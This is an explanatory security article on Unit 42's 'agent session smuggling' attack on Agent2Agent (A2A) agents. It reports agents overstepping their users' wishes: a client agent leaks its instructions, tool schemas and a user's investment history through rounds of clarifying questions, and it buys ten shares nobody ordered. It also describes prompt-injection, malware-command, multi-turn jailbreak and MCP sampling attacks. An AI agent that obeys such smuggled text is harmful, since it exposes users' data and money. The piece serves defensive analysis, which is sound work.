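# Agent session smuggling: Unit 42's 2025 attack on agents that use Google's Agent2Agent protocol

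## What is the Agent2Agent protocol, and how do two agents hold a conversation through it?

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol, a shared set of rules and message formats that lets AI agents from different makers find one another and delegate tasks. Google launched it in April 2025. That October, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack it named agent session smuggling. In this attack, an agent that has accepted a task uses the open conversation to slip extra instructions to the agent that delegated it.

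An agent here is a program in which a language model decides on steps and carries them out with tools. The tools are software functions, such as one that looks up a customer's portfolio or one that places an order for shares. The model writes a request to run a function, and the surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, is a standard for connecting a model to its tools and data. A2A covers the connection between one agent and another. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of A2A, calls the first kind of link vertical and the second horizontal.

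### Why a model can mistake data for an instruction

Prompt injection is text from an outside source that a model wrongly treats as instructions. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, gives a simple example in which a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs against a list of requirements. One candidate, who has no access to the system itself, hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model does so.

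Web developers faced a similar problem decades ago, when text typed into a form could run as a database command. They solved it with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the typed text apart so that the database can never execute the text. Language models have no such separation. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting injections, explains that the developer's instructions, web pages, emails and tool results all go into one sequence and are processed by the same layers of the network.

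Developers label the parts of that sequence, marking one stretch as the user's words and another as a tool's output, but the labels help less than one would hope. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how models internally represent who is speaking and found that models judge this by how a text sounds. If a command on a web page reads like something a user would write, the model represents it in the same region as real user text. The stronger this confusion, the more likely an attack was to succeed, and the researchers could predict this before the model produced any tokens.

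Whether better training could remove the problem altogether is a separate matter, and Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it could not. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the word "should" gets the same numbers in a developer's instruction as in a stranger's email. Suppose an ideal observer sees one such representation and must guess whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with even odds to start from. The lowest error rate the observer can reach is

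P = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It is 0 if they are distributed identically, which leaves the observer tossing a coin, and 1 if they never overlap. Since both sides use the same common words, TV stays below 1 and some error remains.

That argument is solid for single tokens but weaker for the model's later internal states, which also take in the surrounding text. Pant and colleagues assume the overlap in those states rather than deriving it. Their theorem also doesn't cover systems in which a separate program, outside the model, decides whether a tool may run. David C reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion from practice. He writes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated and that designers should plan for the remaining risk. For an agent that works with other agents, the untrusted text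 includes every message those agents send.

### From a Google project to a shared standard

Before A2A, a company that wanted agents from two vendors to work together usually had to write code to connect that particular pair. Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 as a common protocol to replace this custom code. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) listed more than 50 partner companies. On 23 June 2025, Google transferred the specification and its developer tools to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025, *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation*). Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined Google as founding members. That August, IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A.

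Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) confirms both 2025 dates and places version 1.0, the first stable release, in March 2026. Ghumare's two-part developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), gives the exact date as 12 March. On 17 August 2026 the project moved again, to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is hosted by the Linux Foundation and also oversees MCP (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). The foundation has grown from fewer than 40 members at its launch in December 2025 to more than 250, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

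It is harder to say how many people use A2A. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counted over 150 supporting organisations in April 2026 and noted that Google, Microsoft and Amazon had all built the protocol into their cloud platforms. By late August, some 25,000 users of the code-hosting site GitHub had starred the specification, and the Agentic AI Foundation's project page, *Agent2Agent (A2A)*, lists 1,289 contributors from 262 organisations. These numbers measure interest more than traffic. Huawei and Tencent provide better evidence of use. Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant in its operating system, and the agents inside apps, and Tencent's WeChat is among the first big apps to connect to phone assistants in this way. None of these figures measures how often an agent delegates to an agent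 run by a stranger.

A2A is designed to let an agent delegate work to agents outside its trust boundary, the line around components that one operator controls and trusts by default. For example, a bank that runs five agents on its own servers can keep all five inside one boundary.

### One delegation, step by step

Suppose a user of a financial assistant has just looked at an investment portfolio and now asks for news on the AI market. The financial assistant passes the search to a research assistant that another company runs. The financial assistant is the client agent, which delegates the task, and the research assistant is the remote agent, an independent service on the network that takes it. Palo Alto Networks used the same pair of agents in its demonstrations, but neither is malicious in this example. The details below describe version 1.0 of the protocol. Unit 42 published its work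 before that release, when many field names were different but the basic objects were the same.

The client first needs the remote agent's AgentCard, a file that lists the agent's identity, skills, address and login requirements. The card is usually stored at a fixed location on the agent's web domain. For the research assistant, it might list a skill called "market news" with a description and a few sample requests. No standard registry of agents exists, so the financial assistant's developers may have entered the address in advance, or the client may search a catalogue. The client then chooses an agent for the task using either a routing table that the developers wrote or, as Ghumare notes, a language model that reads the listed skills. The remote agent's operator writes everything on the card. Lotfi and colleagues call the card the "sole trust anchor" for everything that follows, and a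 cryptographic signature on it is optional.

The card does not show which model the research assistant uses, what instructions its operator gave it, which tools it calls or what it remembers. The specification calls this opaque execution. The designers chose it so that a research company can sell its service without exposing its methods, and so that agents built on different software can cooperate. As a result, the financial assistant, as the client, cannot check what the research assistant does with the data it receives, how it arrived at its answer or why it asks for a piece of information.

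The calling agent then logs in using a method the card accepts, such as an API key (a secret string that identifies the caller), OAuth 2.0 (the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons), or certificates that both sides present. The credentials travel with the connection, outside the messages, and cover only that connection. If the research assistant passes part of the job to a third agent, that new connection needs its own login. A successful login establishes who is connecting but doesn't check the content of the messages that follow.

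The financial assistant now sends its first message, asking for a briefing on the AI market. Every message carries an identifier, a sender role and one or more parts, which can be text, files or structured data. The protocol has two sender roles, "user" for the client and "agent" for the remote side, so in this exchange the financial assistant itself is the user. To a trivial request the research assistant could reply with a single message and be done. A news search takes longer, so it opens a task, the protocol's unit of work, and the task passes through a series of states:

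| Kind of state | States | What it means for the client |
|---|---|---|
| Active | submitted, working | The remote agent has the task; the client waits or follows its progress |
| Interrupted | input required, authentication required | The remote agent has paused and needs something before it goes on |
| Terminal | completed, failed, canceled, rejected | The task is over and cannot restart |

(A ninth state, "unspecified", is a placeholder.) While the task is active, the client can check its status at intervals, keep a connection open for live updates, or have the remote agent send notifications to a web address.

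### The pause for more input

If the research assistant finds the request too vague, it sets the task to "input required" and attaches a message to ask, for example, whether the briefing should cover chip makers or software companies, and over what period. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for version 1.0, the client's call to send a message does not return by default until the task has either ended or paused. The same call can therefore return either a finished briefing or a further question, and the client's program has to check the task's state to tell which one it has.

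The reference describes "input required" as a need for additional user input, and the "user" in this conversation is the financial assistant. Its developers may well let the model reply without asking the customer. The model still has the customer's portfolio from a minute earlier, so it might answer that the customer mostly holds chip makers and that the past week will do. That answer would save the customer time, as delegation is supposed to, but it would also send a fact about the customer's holdings to another company without the customer taking any part in the decision.

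Once the client has replied, the task returns to "working". The research assistant can then pause it again with another question. Lotfi and colleagues turned the specification into a formal model of 37 states and 76 transitions, and found that this loop can repeat without limit. That is reasonable enough for honest work, since nobody can say in advance how many clarifications a difficult job will need. A client that needs to limit the number of questions has to set its own limit.

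The protocol has stricter rules for the pause for authentication, which a remote agent uses when it needs a credential or a human approval. According to the second part of Ghumare's guide, credentials should arrive through a separate channel, because every agent along a chain of delegation could read them in the ordinary messages. Entering this state also does not itself give the remote agent the permission it has asked for.

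### What the session remembers, and what the user sees

When the search is done, the research assistant marks the task "completed" and returns the briefing as an artifact, the protocol's term for a task's output. Any further message to that task produces an error, but the agents can continue the conversation using two identifiers that the remote agent issued at the start.

The task identifier belongs to this one search. The context identifier groups all the tasks and messages of one session, a series of messages between two agents in which earlier messages are remembered. Each message and its reply make up one turn. If the user later asks how the same news affects suppliers, the financial assistant opens a new task but sends the old context identifier, and it can also refer to the earlier task. *Life of a Task*, a page from the project's documentation, explains that an agent built on a language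 model uses the context identifier to manage what text its model receives. The software company MuleSoft describes one implementation, in which a broker passes tasks between agents and loads the earlier conversation into a new task when the caller reuses the identifier. The identifier is only a label. The agents store the earlier messages, so a sentence from the second turn can still affect what a model does in the tenth.

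The financial assistant then reads the briefing and summarizes it for the user, who has typed only one line. Palo Alto Networks points out that users typically see only this final response. Developers can inspect the intermediate turns in logs and test interfaces, but an ordinary chat window doesn't show them. The summary could look exactly the same even if the research assistant had stopped four times to ask about the customer's holdings.

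## How does agent session smuggling work, and what did Unit 42 show?

An honest research assistant pauses a task because it needs to know something before it can go on. In agent session smuggling, a malicious one uses the same opening to push the client towards something its user never asked for. Unit 42 published the attack on 31 October, in *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (2025), and broke it into three steps:

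1. The client agent opens a session with an ordinary request, such as a search for market news.
2. The remote agent starts work and, while the session is open, sends the client extra instructions over several turns.
3. The remote agent returns the answer the client was waiting for, and the exchange ends normally.

The remote agent can't reach the client's tools or files itself. It can only send text, and the attack works if the client's model acts on that text. For example, a research assistant with no access to a brokerage account can't buy shares, but its message may be enough to make the financial assistant, which has access, place the order. Smuggled instructions can also make the client hand over data, or mislead it about the conversation so that it makes bad decisions later.

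The third step keeps the user from noticing the attack, because someone who asks for news and gets a decent briefing has no reason to investigate.

The attack can begin only after the client connects to a malicious agent. Unit 42 describes two ways this could happen. An attacker could publish an AgentCard that imitates a legitimate agent's name and skills, or an agent the client already trusts could become malicious after a change to its card or code.

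### How a rogue agent differs from a poisoned document

The job candidate who hid a line in a CV had to write it in advance, couldn't see how the model responded and couldn't try another line if the first one failed. A remote agent in an open session has none of these limits, and Unit 42 cites four properties to argue that the threat is more serious.

The attack is stateful, since it relies on the session's memory of earlier messages. It is also multi-turn, so the attacker can ask for little in each message. Unit 42 calls it autonomous and adaptive because a remote agent that runs on a language model can base each message on the client's last reply, the original request and the user's identity. End users can't detect the attack because they don't see the intermediate turns.

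The first demonstration shows another difference, which Unit 42 doesn't list. Messages in a session travel both ways, so the client can leak data just by answering a question. A poisoned document can't receive data, so an attacker who uses one has to get the model to send the data out with a tool, such as email or a web request.

### The two agents

Unit 42 built both agents with Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), an open-source toolkit, and connected them through A2A. Unit 42's *AIエージェントが暴走するとき* (2025), the Japanese edition of the post, gives the settings:

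| | Financial assistant | Research assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Part in the attack | Client agent, victim | Remote agent, attacker |
| Starting point | ADK's financial advisor sample | ADK's data analyst sample |
| Intended job | Fetch financial news, manage a portfolio, trade | Find and summarise company news |
| Model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Tools | get_portfolio, get_profile, buy_stock, sell_stock | Google Search |

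The attacker therefore ran on the lighter of the two models, and its only tool was a search engine. The researchers watched the agents through ADK's developer interface, which displays every internal step.

### Chat history for a news briefing

In the first demonstration, the user asked the financial assistant for the investment portfolio and profile, then for a briefing on the AI market. The financial assistant delegated the briefing to the research assistant, which first asked a series of clarifying questions that looked harmless. The financial assistant answered them.

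In the financial assistant's log, the request to the research assistant is in row 10 and the final result is in row 28. The seventeen rows in between alternate between function calls and function responses. If each exchange takes two rows, there were about eight rounds of questions over a single news briefing. During those rounds, the financial assistant gradually disclosed its own configuration and the user's earlier conversation.

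Unit 42 wanted to obtain the chat history, the system instructions (a developer's standing instructions to an agent), the list of tools and the tools' schemas, which specify each tool's name and expected inputs. After the attack, the research assistant's log contained the financial assistant's capabilities, the tool schemas and the entire session history. That history included details of the user's investments because the user had looked at the portfolio before the attack.

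None of the financial assistant's four tools sends data to an outsider. The data left in the assistant's answers to clarifying questions from the agent it had delegated a task to. Those questions were an attack only because of their content. This stretches the usual idea of prompt injection a little, because a clarifying question isn't obviously an instruction, and answering one is part of a client agent's job.

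### Ten shares nobody ordered

In the second demonstration, the attacker aimed to make the financial assistant use buy_stock. The user again asked for news, and the financial assistant again delegated the request (row 7 of its log). The research assistant sent back what Unit 42 calls additional processing requirements. It also sent a proper news summary (row 12).

Unit 42 counts rows 8 to 11 as four actions that the user had not requested, and they led to a purchase of 10 shares on the user's behalf. However, the highlighted part of the log includes both the call to buy_stock and the tool's response, so the assistant may have made fewer than four separate decisions.

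This attack required the attacker to know in advance which tools the financial assistant had. Unit 42 suggests that an attacker could learn this from public information or by running the first attack beforehand. The latter is plausible because the first demonstration produced the tool schemas that the second attack needs. But Unit 42 did not show both attacks in a single session.

### How far two logs go as evidence

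In Unit 42's logs, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro bought shares at least once because an outside agent prompted it to, so the attack is possible. Unit 42 reports neither the number of attempts nor a success rate, so it is unclear how often the attack would work.

Even if the purchase worked on the first and only try, one success in one trial is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true success rate above 5%. The rate for an attacker with a single try could be lower still if the researchers revised their approach over many runs until one worked, which would be normal for a proof of concept. Unit 42 also reports results for only one victim model, and none with a defence switched on.

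Unit 42 didn't compare session smuggling with a one-off injection, which is the most serious gap in the evidence that sessions create a more dangerous kind of attack. The purchase took only four rows of the log, and a single line in a web page might have led the same assistant to make it. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much the session added. The first demonstration is stronger evidence because it involved about eight rounds of questioning, which isn't possible with an injection in a document.

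The evidence for adaptation is also weak. Showing it would have required an attacker that changed its approach after a refusal, and the researchers describe no such case. They also did not publish the instructions they gave the research assistant, so readers can't tell which of its messages the model devised and which the researchers had planned.

The setup also favoured the attacker. According to Unit 42, the attacker's only obstacle is getting the victim to contact a rogue agent, but the researchers built both agents and so didn't have to overcome it. That could be hard against a bank whose assistant delegates only to a few firms under contract. The purchase didn't need anyone's approval either. A real broker may well ask the customer to confirm an order, and Unit 42 recommends a confirmation step for sensitive actions.

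The developer interface and the logs showed the exchanges, so the claim that the attack is undetectable holds only for users of an ordinary chat window. Even those users would presumably notice ten extra shares in the portfolio eventually. The leak in the first demonstration would be harder to discover, because it changes nothing in the user's account.

At the time of publication, Unit 42 had not seen anyone use the attack outside its own tests. But it called the risk realistic because the attack is easy to carry out once the two agents are connected.

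### Do agents trust other agents too easily?

Unit 42 relies on earlier research for two of its general claims. One is that developers often design agents to trust the agents they work with. The evidence comes from a malware experiment in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, in which Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to make models run a command that would give an attacker remote control of the computer. They gave the command directly to the model, hid it in a document that the agent would retrieve, or had another agent pass it on.

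Unit 42 linked to the first version of the paper, from July 2025, which covers 17 models. A later version covers 18 models and tries six malicious prompts on each, and its figures are very different:

| How the command arrived | Models that ran it, first version | Models that ran it, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 41.2% | 94.4% |
| Hidden in a retrieved document | 52.9% | 83.3% |
| From another agent | 82.4% (14 of 17) | 100% (18 of 18) |

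The later version contains the result closest to Unit 42's case. It adds Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind the financial assistant, which refused the command when it came from a document but ran it when it came from another agent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attacker's model in Unit 42's tests, was one of three models that resisted the other agent in the first version, but it complied in the later one.

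In the experiment behind these numbers, the influence ran in the opposite direction from Unit 42's attack. The calling agent had read a poisoned document and passed the command to the agent it called, whose system prompt told it to carry out other agents' instructions. Unit 42's victim was the calling agent, and nothing in its role required it to obey the agent it called. The experiment shows that an agent given the job of following other agents' instructions will often do so, which is weaker evidence about whether a calling agent will obey the agent it calls.

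The comparison between routes is also flawed. In the direct test, the researchers asked the model to judge whether the text was malicious and to run the command only if it seemed safe. This could easily have made the models more careful than in the other tests, where an ordinary user made an ordinary request. Comparing the document with the other agent avoids this problem, but the gap in the first version is fairly small. Seven models ran the command only when another agent sent it, and two ran it only when it came from a document. If the route made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

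The first version also contains errors. Its analysis section repeats the comparison with percentages of 46.2, 69.2 and 84.6, which fit 13 models, not 17. In the later version, the direct command succeeds more often than the hidden document, reversing their original order, but the request from another agent is still the most successful of the three routes.

In a follow-up test in the later version, Lupinacci and colleagues gave three models a tool that could only check a network connection. None of them ran the malware for another agent, because each passed on only the network address. All three ran the malware when the tool wrapped a more flexible program. An attacker who wants an unauthorised share purchase doesn't need a flexible tool, because buy_stock is designed to buy shares.

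### Are several turns harder to resist than one?

Unit 42 also claims that attacks spread over several turns are much harder to defend against, citing *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). In that study, experienced human testers used a chat window to try to jailbreak models, which means talking them into producing harmful answers they are trained to refuse. The testers worked through 240 harmful requests against each of four defences, with up to 30 minutes per attempt and no view of the model's internals.

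They succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences whose developers had reported single-digit success rates for automated, single-turn attacks. Their success rate was 70.4% against CYGNET, a defence that alters a model's internal activity, while the automated attacks in its developers' tests had a 0% success rate. Almost 92% of the successful conversations took more than one turn. The published collection of jailbreaks, which also includes some from a separate test on biosecurity questions, averages between five and six prompts per conversation.

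The study can't separate the effect of a longer conversation from the effect of human ingenuity, because it didn't limit the human testers to a single message. Li and colleagues suggest testing that condition in future work. They also urge caution in comparing the human success rates with the automated ones, because the set-ups differed.

All four defences protected the same small model, Llama 3 8B. The testers were people, not AI agents, and they were trying to get harmful text, whereas Unit 42's attack was meant to obtain private data and trigger a share purchase. The tests still show that a defence that holds against single messages can fail in a conversation, which also matters when testing agents. Neither study measured whether a model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash can get past another model's defences over a conversation as skilled people did in 2024.

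### Later tests

No one appears to have published a repeat of Unit 42's demonstrations, on the original models or newer ones, although someone may have run a similar test under another name. *Loopjacking* (2026), a paper on attacks that misuse a human's approval, discusses session smuggling as an earlier attack that can change what an agent attempts to do.

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026), the closest later experiment, ran six attacks on the A2A project's official demonstration agents for travel, healthcare and finance. Several of the attacks succeeded every time. None of the six is session smuggling, but one also uses the pause for more input, except that the attacker is the client instead of the server. The attacker sends requests that leave many tasks waiting for input and then never replies, so the unfinished tasks use up the server's capacity.

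Another of the six, capability cloaking, is more similar to agent session smuggling. A remote agent advertises only harmless skills on its AgentCard and hides its other functions, much as Unit 42's research assistant presented itself as a news service. The researchers placed one such agent in an otherwise honest system and measured how much the system's performance on ordinary tasks fell. They did not test whether the agent could persuade its client to disclose a conversation or place an order.

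## Was the protocol at fault, and how did Google and the maintainers respond?

Unit 42 wrote that its research revealed no vulnerability in the A2A protocol, and that the technique would affect any stateful protocol. On this view, the weak point is the client agent's trust in the remote agent.

The demonstrations fit that reading. As far as the logs show, the research assistant sent ordinary messages over a connection that the financial assistant had opened. It did not need to steal a password or break encryption. The protocol carried the messages correctly, but the financial assistant's model mishandled them.

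Whether A2A is at fault depends on what one expects of a protocol. Red Hat (2025) explains that A2A treats agents as standard enterprise applications. A2A's designers applied a security model that makes sense for ordinary software to agents that sometimes follow instructions in the data they receive. If an accounting program receives an invoice with "now transfer 10,000 euros" in the comments field, it stores the comment, but a client agent built on a language model might make the transfer.

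### Is MCP any safer?

Unit 42 argues that the attack exploits A2A in ways "not possible in MCP". It says MCP servers generally handle each tool call in isolation and keep no history, so an attacker can't build on earlier turns. The servers also typically run fixed code without a language model, so they can't adapt.

Both reasons describe how developers usually build MCP servers, but MCP doesn't require that design. An operator can store earlier calls in a database or put a language model behind a tool. The protocol also had sessions. In version 2025-11-25, dated less than four weeks after Unit 42's post, a client began with a handshake, and the server issued a session identifier that every later request had to include.

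The server's memory may matter less than Unit 42 suggests, because the client's model keeps tool results in its own conversation. A server that stores nothing between calls could still reply that it needs the customer's holdings to finish the search, and the model could call the tool again and include them.

Unit 42's own later work weakens the comparison further. It concerns sampling, an MCP feature that lets a server send a prompt to the client and have the client's model answer it. Palo Alto Networks built a malicious server with a tool for summarising code and connected it to a widely used coding assistant, which it did not name. The server added hidden instructions to the end of its summary prompt, and the researchers tried three versions:

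- The model wrote a fictional story as well as the summary, using about 1,000 extra words' worth of computing at the user's expense. The user saw only the summary.
- The model put an instruction into its own answer, where it became part of the conversation. When the user asked a follow-up question, the assistant replied in pirate speak.
- The model called a tool named writeFile and saved a file on the user's computer, which the user had not requested.

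An MCP server can therefore influence a client's model in later turns and trigger a tool call that nobody requested. In the pirate test, the only memory involved was the client's conversation history. Sampling also let the server use a language model without running one itself.

These tests still did not fully reproduce session smuggling. The researchers fixed the hidden instructions in advance, so no attacker adapted to the coding assistant's replies. The malicious server supplied the writeFile tool, whereas Unit 42's research assistant got its victim to use the victim's own buy_stock tool. The coding assistant also hid the evidence by condensing tool output before displaying it, which other products may not do. Unit 42 was probably right that a typical MCP server is a less capable attacker than a typical A2A agent, but its claim of "not possible" was too strong.

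MCP's maintainers later removed sessions and the opening handshake in version 2026-07-28, mainly so that any copy of a server can handle any request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced the final release on 28 July. The maintainers also deprecated sampling, but it will keep working in every version published within a year of that release.

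Another new rule allows a server to ask the client for something only while processing one of the client's requests. Earlier versions merely recommended this. A similar rule in A2A would not have stopped Unit 42's attack, because the research assistant sent its questions while working on the financial assistant's request.

The new MCP also still allows multi-turn exchanges. A server can return a result marked "inputRequired" with a list of questions, and the client repeats its call with the answers. A server that needs to keep state between calls can issue a label, such as a basket number, for the model to include in later calls. The maintainers recommend this pattern and point out that an application can keep state even if the protocol is stateless.

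### Eleven gaps in the A2A specification

In September 2026, Lotfi and colleagues were much more critical of A2A in *A2ABREAK*. They used language models to turn version 1.0 of the specification into 929 formal statements, then used these to build a model of the protocol's states. They searched the model for missing rules and tried to refute each suspected weakness. Three of the researchers then reviewed by hand the suspected weaknesses that had not been refuted.

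A weakness counted only if the attack worked while everyone, including the attacker, followed every mandatory and recommended rule and turned on every optional safeguard. Five runs produced 17 candidates, and the automated check kept 16. The reviewers confirmed 11 of those, rejected four and found one duplicate. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without the state model, it proposed nine attacks, and none passed the same check.

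Leaving out the duplicate, 11 of 15 candidates were real, a precision of 73.3%. Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6%, which is less informative. F1 combines precision (P) with recall (R), the share of all real weaknesses that a method finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With a precision of 73.3%, the formula gives 84.6% only if recall is 100%. But the reviewers examined only the candidates that the method produced, so they could not know how many weaknesses it missed.

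The confirmed weaknesses cover most of a task's life:

| Stage | What the specification leaves open |
|---|---|
| Finding an agent | Nobody verifies the skills on an AgentCard; the rules on which signing keys to trust have a gap |
| Starting a task | A client can enter another client's context |
| Working on a task | Live updates can continue after access ends; outputs sent in pieces lack an integrity check; circumstances can change between a permission check and the action; notification addresses go unverified |
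| Pausing a task | Permissions can grow in scope; the original user's identity gets lost along a chain of agents; agents can wait for one another in a circle; a paused task has no time limit |

Entering another client's context, which Lotfi and colleagues call cross-client context injection, is one of the two findings they consider most severe. Suppose the research assistant is honest this time, and the financial assistant has been talking to it under context identifier X. The attack then takes four steps:

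1. An intruder logs in to the research assistant as a client, with its own valid credentials.
2. It sends a message that carries context identifier X but no task identifier, as for any follow-up task.
3. The research assistant's server checks only that the context and task identifiers are consistent. Since the message names no task, the check passes and the server opens a new task in X.
4. The research assistant answers the intruder using the financial assistant's earlier conversation.

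The answer can reveal what the financial assistant said about its customer. The intruder's message also becomes part of the history, where it can distort the answers the financial assistant receives later. The intruder can repeat both steps any number of times.

The cause is that version 1.0 requires a server to check whether a caller may see a task but doesn't require the same check for a context. Lotfi and colleagues propose that the server record which client created each context and reject everyone else unless the owner has shared it. They tested the idea in Alloy, a tool that searches a formal model for counterexamples. Alloy found one under the existing rules, and adding the ownership rule removed it.

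It is less clear how serious this is in practice. The intruder must already know the identifier, as Lotfi and colleagues assume. If servers use long random identifiers, the intruder could not realistically guess one and would need a leak. The researchers also analysed the specification without testing any implementation, and they leave an executable test bed to future work. A server that already ties each context to a login would not have the problem.

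Cross-client context injection is also a different attack from session smuggling. It comes from another client that isn't part of the conversation, whereas Unit 42's attack comes from the agent that the client gave a task to. An ownership check would block the other client's messages but not that agent's.

The problem of unverified skills is closer to Unit 42's case. A rogue agent advertises abilities it doesn't have, accepts a task that contains confidential data, copies the data and returns invented results. As in Unit 42's attack, the attacker is the hired agent, but here it takes only what the client sends with the task and doesn't persuade the client to do anything else.

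The two groups' factual claims are therefore compatible, because A2A can have eleven gaps without session smuggling depending on any of them. The groups disagree about what a protocol should provide. Lotfi and colleagues consider a specification flawed if it vaguely leaves a safeguard to developers. *Safeguarding AI Agents*, an earlier Palo Alto Networks paper on A2A by Fu, Chen and colleagues, calls the protocol "robust and secure by design". The paper compares A2A to HTTPS, the encrypted connection used by websites, because the safety of both depends on how people set up the software at each end. Palo Alto Networks sells protection for such software, so this view suits its business, though that doesn't make the view wrong.

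### What could a specification forbid?

A specification can set rules that a program can check, such as who may send a message, in what order, in what format and by when. Such rules don't cover what a message means, so they can't be used to distinguish an honest clarifying question from one that begins a theft when both have the same wording.

The maintainers could limit how many times a remote agent may pause a task to ask a question. A limit of three would probably have cut short the leak in Unit 42's first demonstration, which took about eight rounds. The limit would have done little to prevent the share purchase, which needed only a few rows of the log. It would also end legitimate tasks that need a fourth question.

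Limiting the answers looks more promising. In the MCP maintainers' example, a server asks whether to delete three files and specifies that the reply must be yes or no. If A2A allowed only such replies, eight of them could convey at most 256 (2⁸) different messages, far too few to carry a chat history. But many legitimate questions need a free-text field, which would let the history leak again. The restriction also wouldn't stop a remote agent from putting an instruction to buy shares in the question.

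In May 2025, five months before Unit 42's post, *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) called for changes to the protocol to protect sensitive data. A rule could require a person to approve any release of such data, but the remote agent would have no way to tell whether a person or a model had approved it.

A2A was even less able to block the share purchase. It handles messages between agents, and the financial assistant bought the shares by calling its own buy_stock tool, so the order never passed through A2A.

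### What Google and the maintainers did

Google doesn't appear to have commented publicly on session smuggling. Unit 42's post doesn't mention a patch or any disclosure to Google. It says Palo Alto Networks shared the findings with the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members exchange information about attacks.

The lack of a patch is to be expected if the protocol had no vulnerability to fix. The lack of any mention of disclosure is a little more informative. When Unit 42 studied Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI systems, it reported that it had shared its research with Google and worked with the company's security team, and that Google had revised its documentation. The absence of a similar account for session smuggling suggests that no such exchange took place, but doesn't prove it.

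Google had some contact with Palo Alto Networks about A2A's risks before the attack became public. Fu and colleagues credit a "Google coordination team", Narayan Sundar and Munish Khetrapal, but don't explain what the two contributed. They warn that a compromised remote agent may craft responses to mislead its clients, and that a trusted agent may turn malicious after a client has connected to it, but they don't describe an agent that spreads its instructions over several turns.

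The A2A project's official code samples also carry a warning that developers should treat any agent outside their direct control as potentially untrusted, and handle its card, messages, outputs and task statuses as untrusted input. The warning covers every channel that the research assistant used.

One of Google's own examples did not follow that advice. Fu and colleagues reproduce the standing instructions for its delegating agent, which include information from the remote agents' cards. The instructions tell the model to focus mainly on the most recent parts of the conversation, which in a delegated task may well come from the remote agent. They don't tell it to distrust anything a remote agent sends.

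Version 0.3 of the A2A specification added a signature field to the AgentCard in July 2025, three months before Unit 42's post, so signatures can't have been a response to it. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, specified exactly how to sign and verify a card. The publisher first writes the card in a standard form, with fixed ordering and spacing, so that the same content always produces the same bytes. It then signs those bytes with a private key, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key. If the card's content later changes, the check fails. As Ghumare points out, the client must still decide whether it trusts the organisation that holds the key.

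Version 1.0 also added authorization rules for when a task pauses for authentication. The client can accept the remote agent's request, negotiate, refuse or pass it on to its own caller. A credential the agent obtains during one pause does not automatically cover later messages in the same task. But according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from the open-source agent infrastructure project AGNTCY, version 1.0 doesn't define what a permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it.

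These rules would not have applied in Unit 42's second demonstration, because the financial assistant already had permission to trade and the research assistant never needed it. No public source appears to connect any change in version 1.0 to Unit 42's work.

Lotfi and colleagues also found a gap in the new rules. When an authorization request passes up a chain of agents, it doesn't identify the agent that started it, so it seems to the user to come from the assistant they are using. An agent in the middle of the chain can also keep a forwarded credential and reuse it. The researchers reported this problem and cross-client context injection to the A2A maintainers and proposed fixes. The project's Technical Steering Committee has replied and is working with them on changes to the specification, but the researchers report no finished change.

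### OWASP and MITRE ATLAS

The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of threats released by the software security nonprofit OWASP on 9 December 2025, covers at least the general problem. Its seventh category is insecure communication between agents. OWASP's (2025) announcement gives the example of spoofed messages misdirecting groups of agents. This doesn't fit session smuggling, because the messages to the financial assistant came from the agent they appeared to come from.

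Palo Alto Networks' summary of the list describes the category more broadly. It includes a lack of "semantic validation" (checks on what agents' messages mean), which does fit the attack. The share purchase also resembles OWASP's second category, in which an attacker manipulates an agent into misusing a legitimate tool. Neither description mentions session smuggling by name.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, doesn't appear to have a separate entry for agent session smuggling. The security company Zenity contributed a case called SesameOp to the catalogue's first update of 2026. In that case, attackers controlled a backdoor by hiding commands in traffic to OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building agents, whereas Unit 42's research assistant had to persuade another agent to act.

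## Which defences would stop the attack, and what should deployments change?

Unit 42 recommends four measures against session smuggling but does not report testing any of them. The middle columns of the table below are therefore inferred from the two demonstrations, and the last column lists the closest existing measurements.

| Measure | Ten unordered shares | Chat history leaked in replies | Closest measurement |
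|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-band confirmation | Stops the purchase if the user reads the prompt | Misses the leak unless disclosures also need approval | None |
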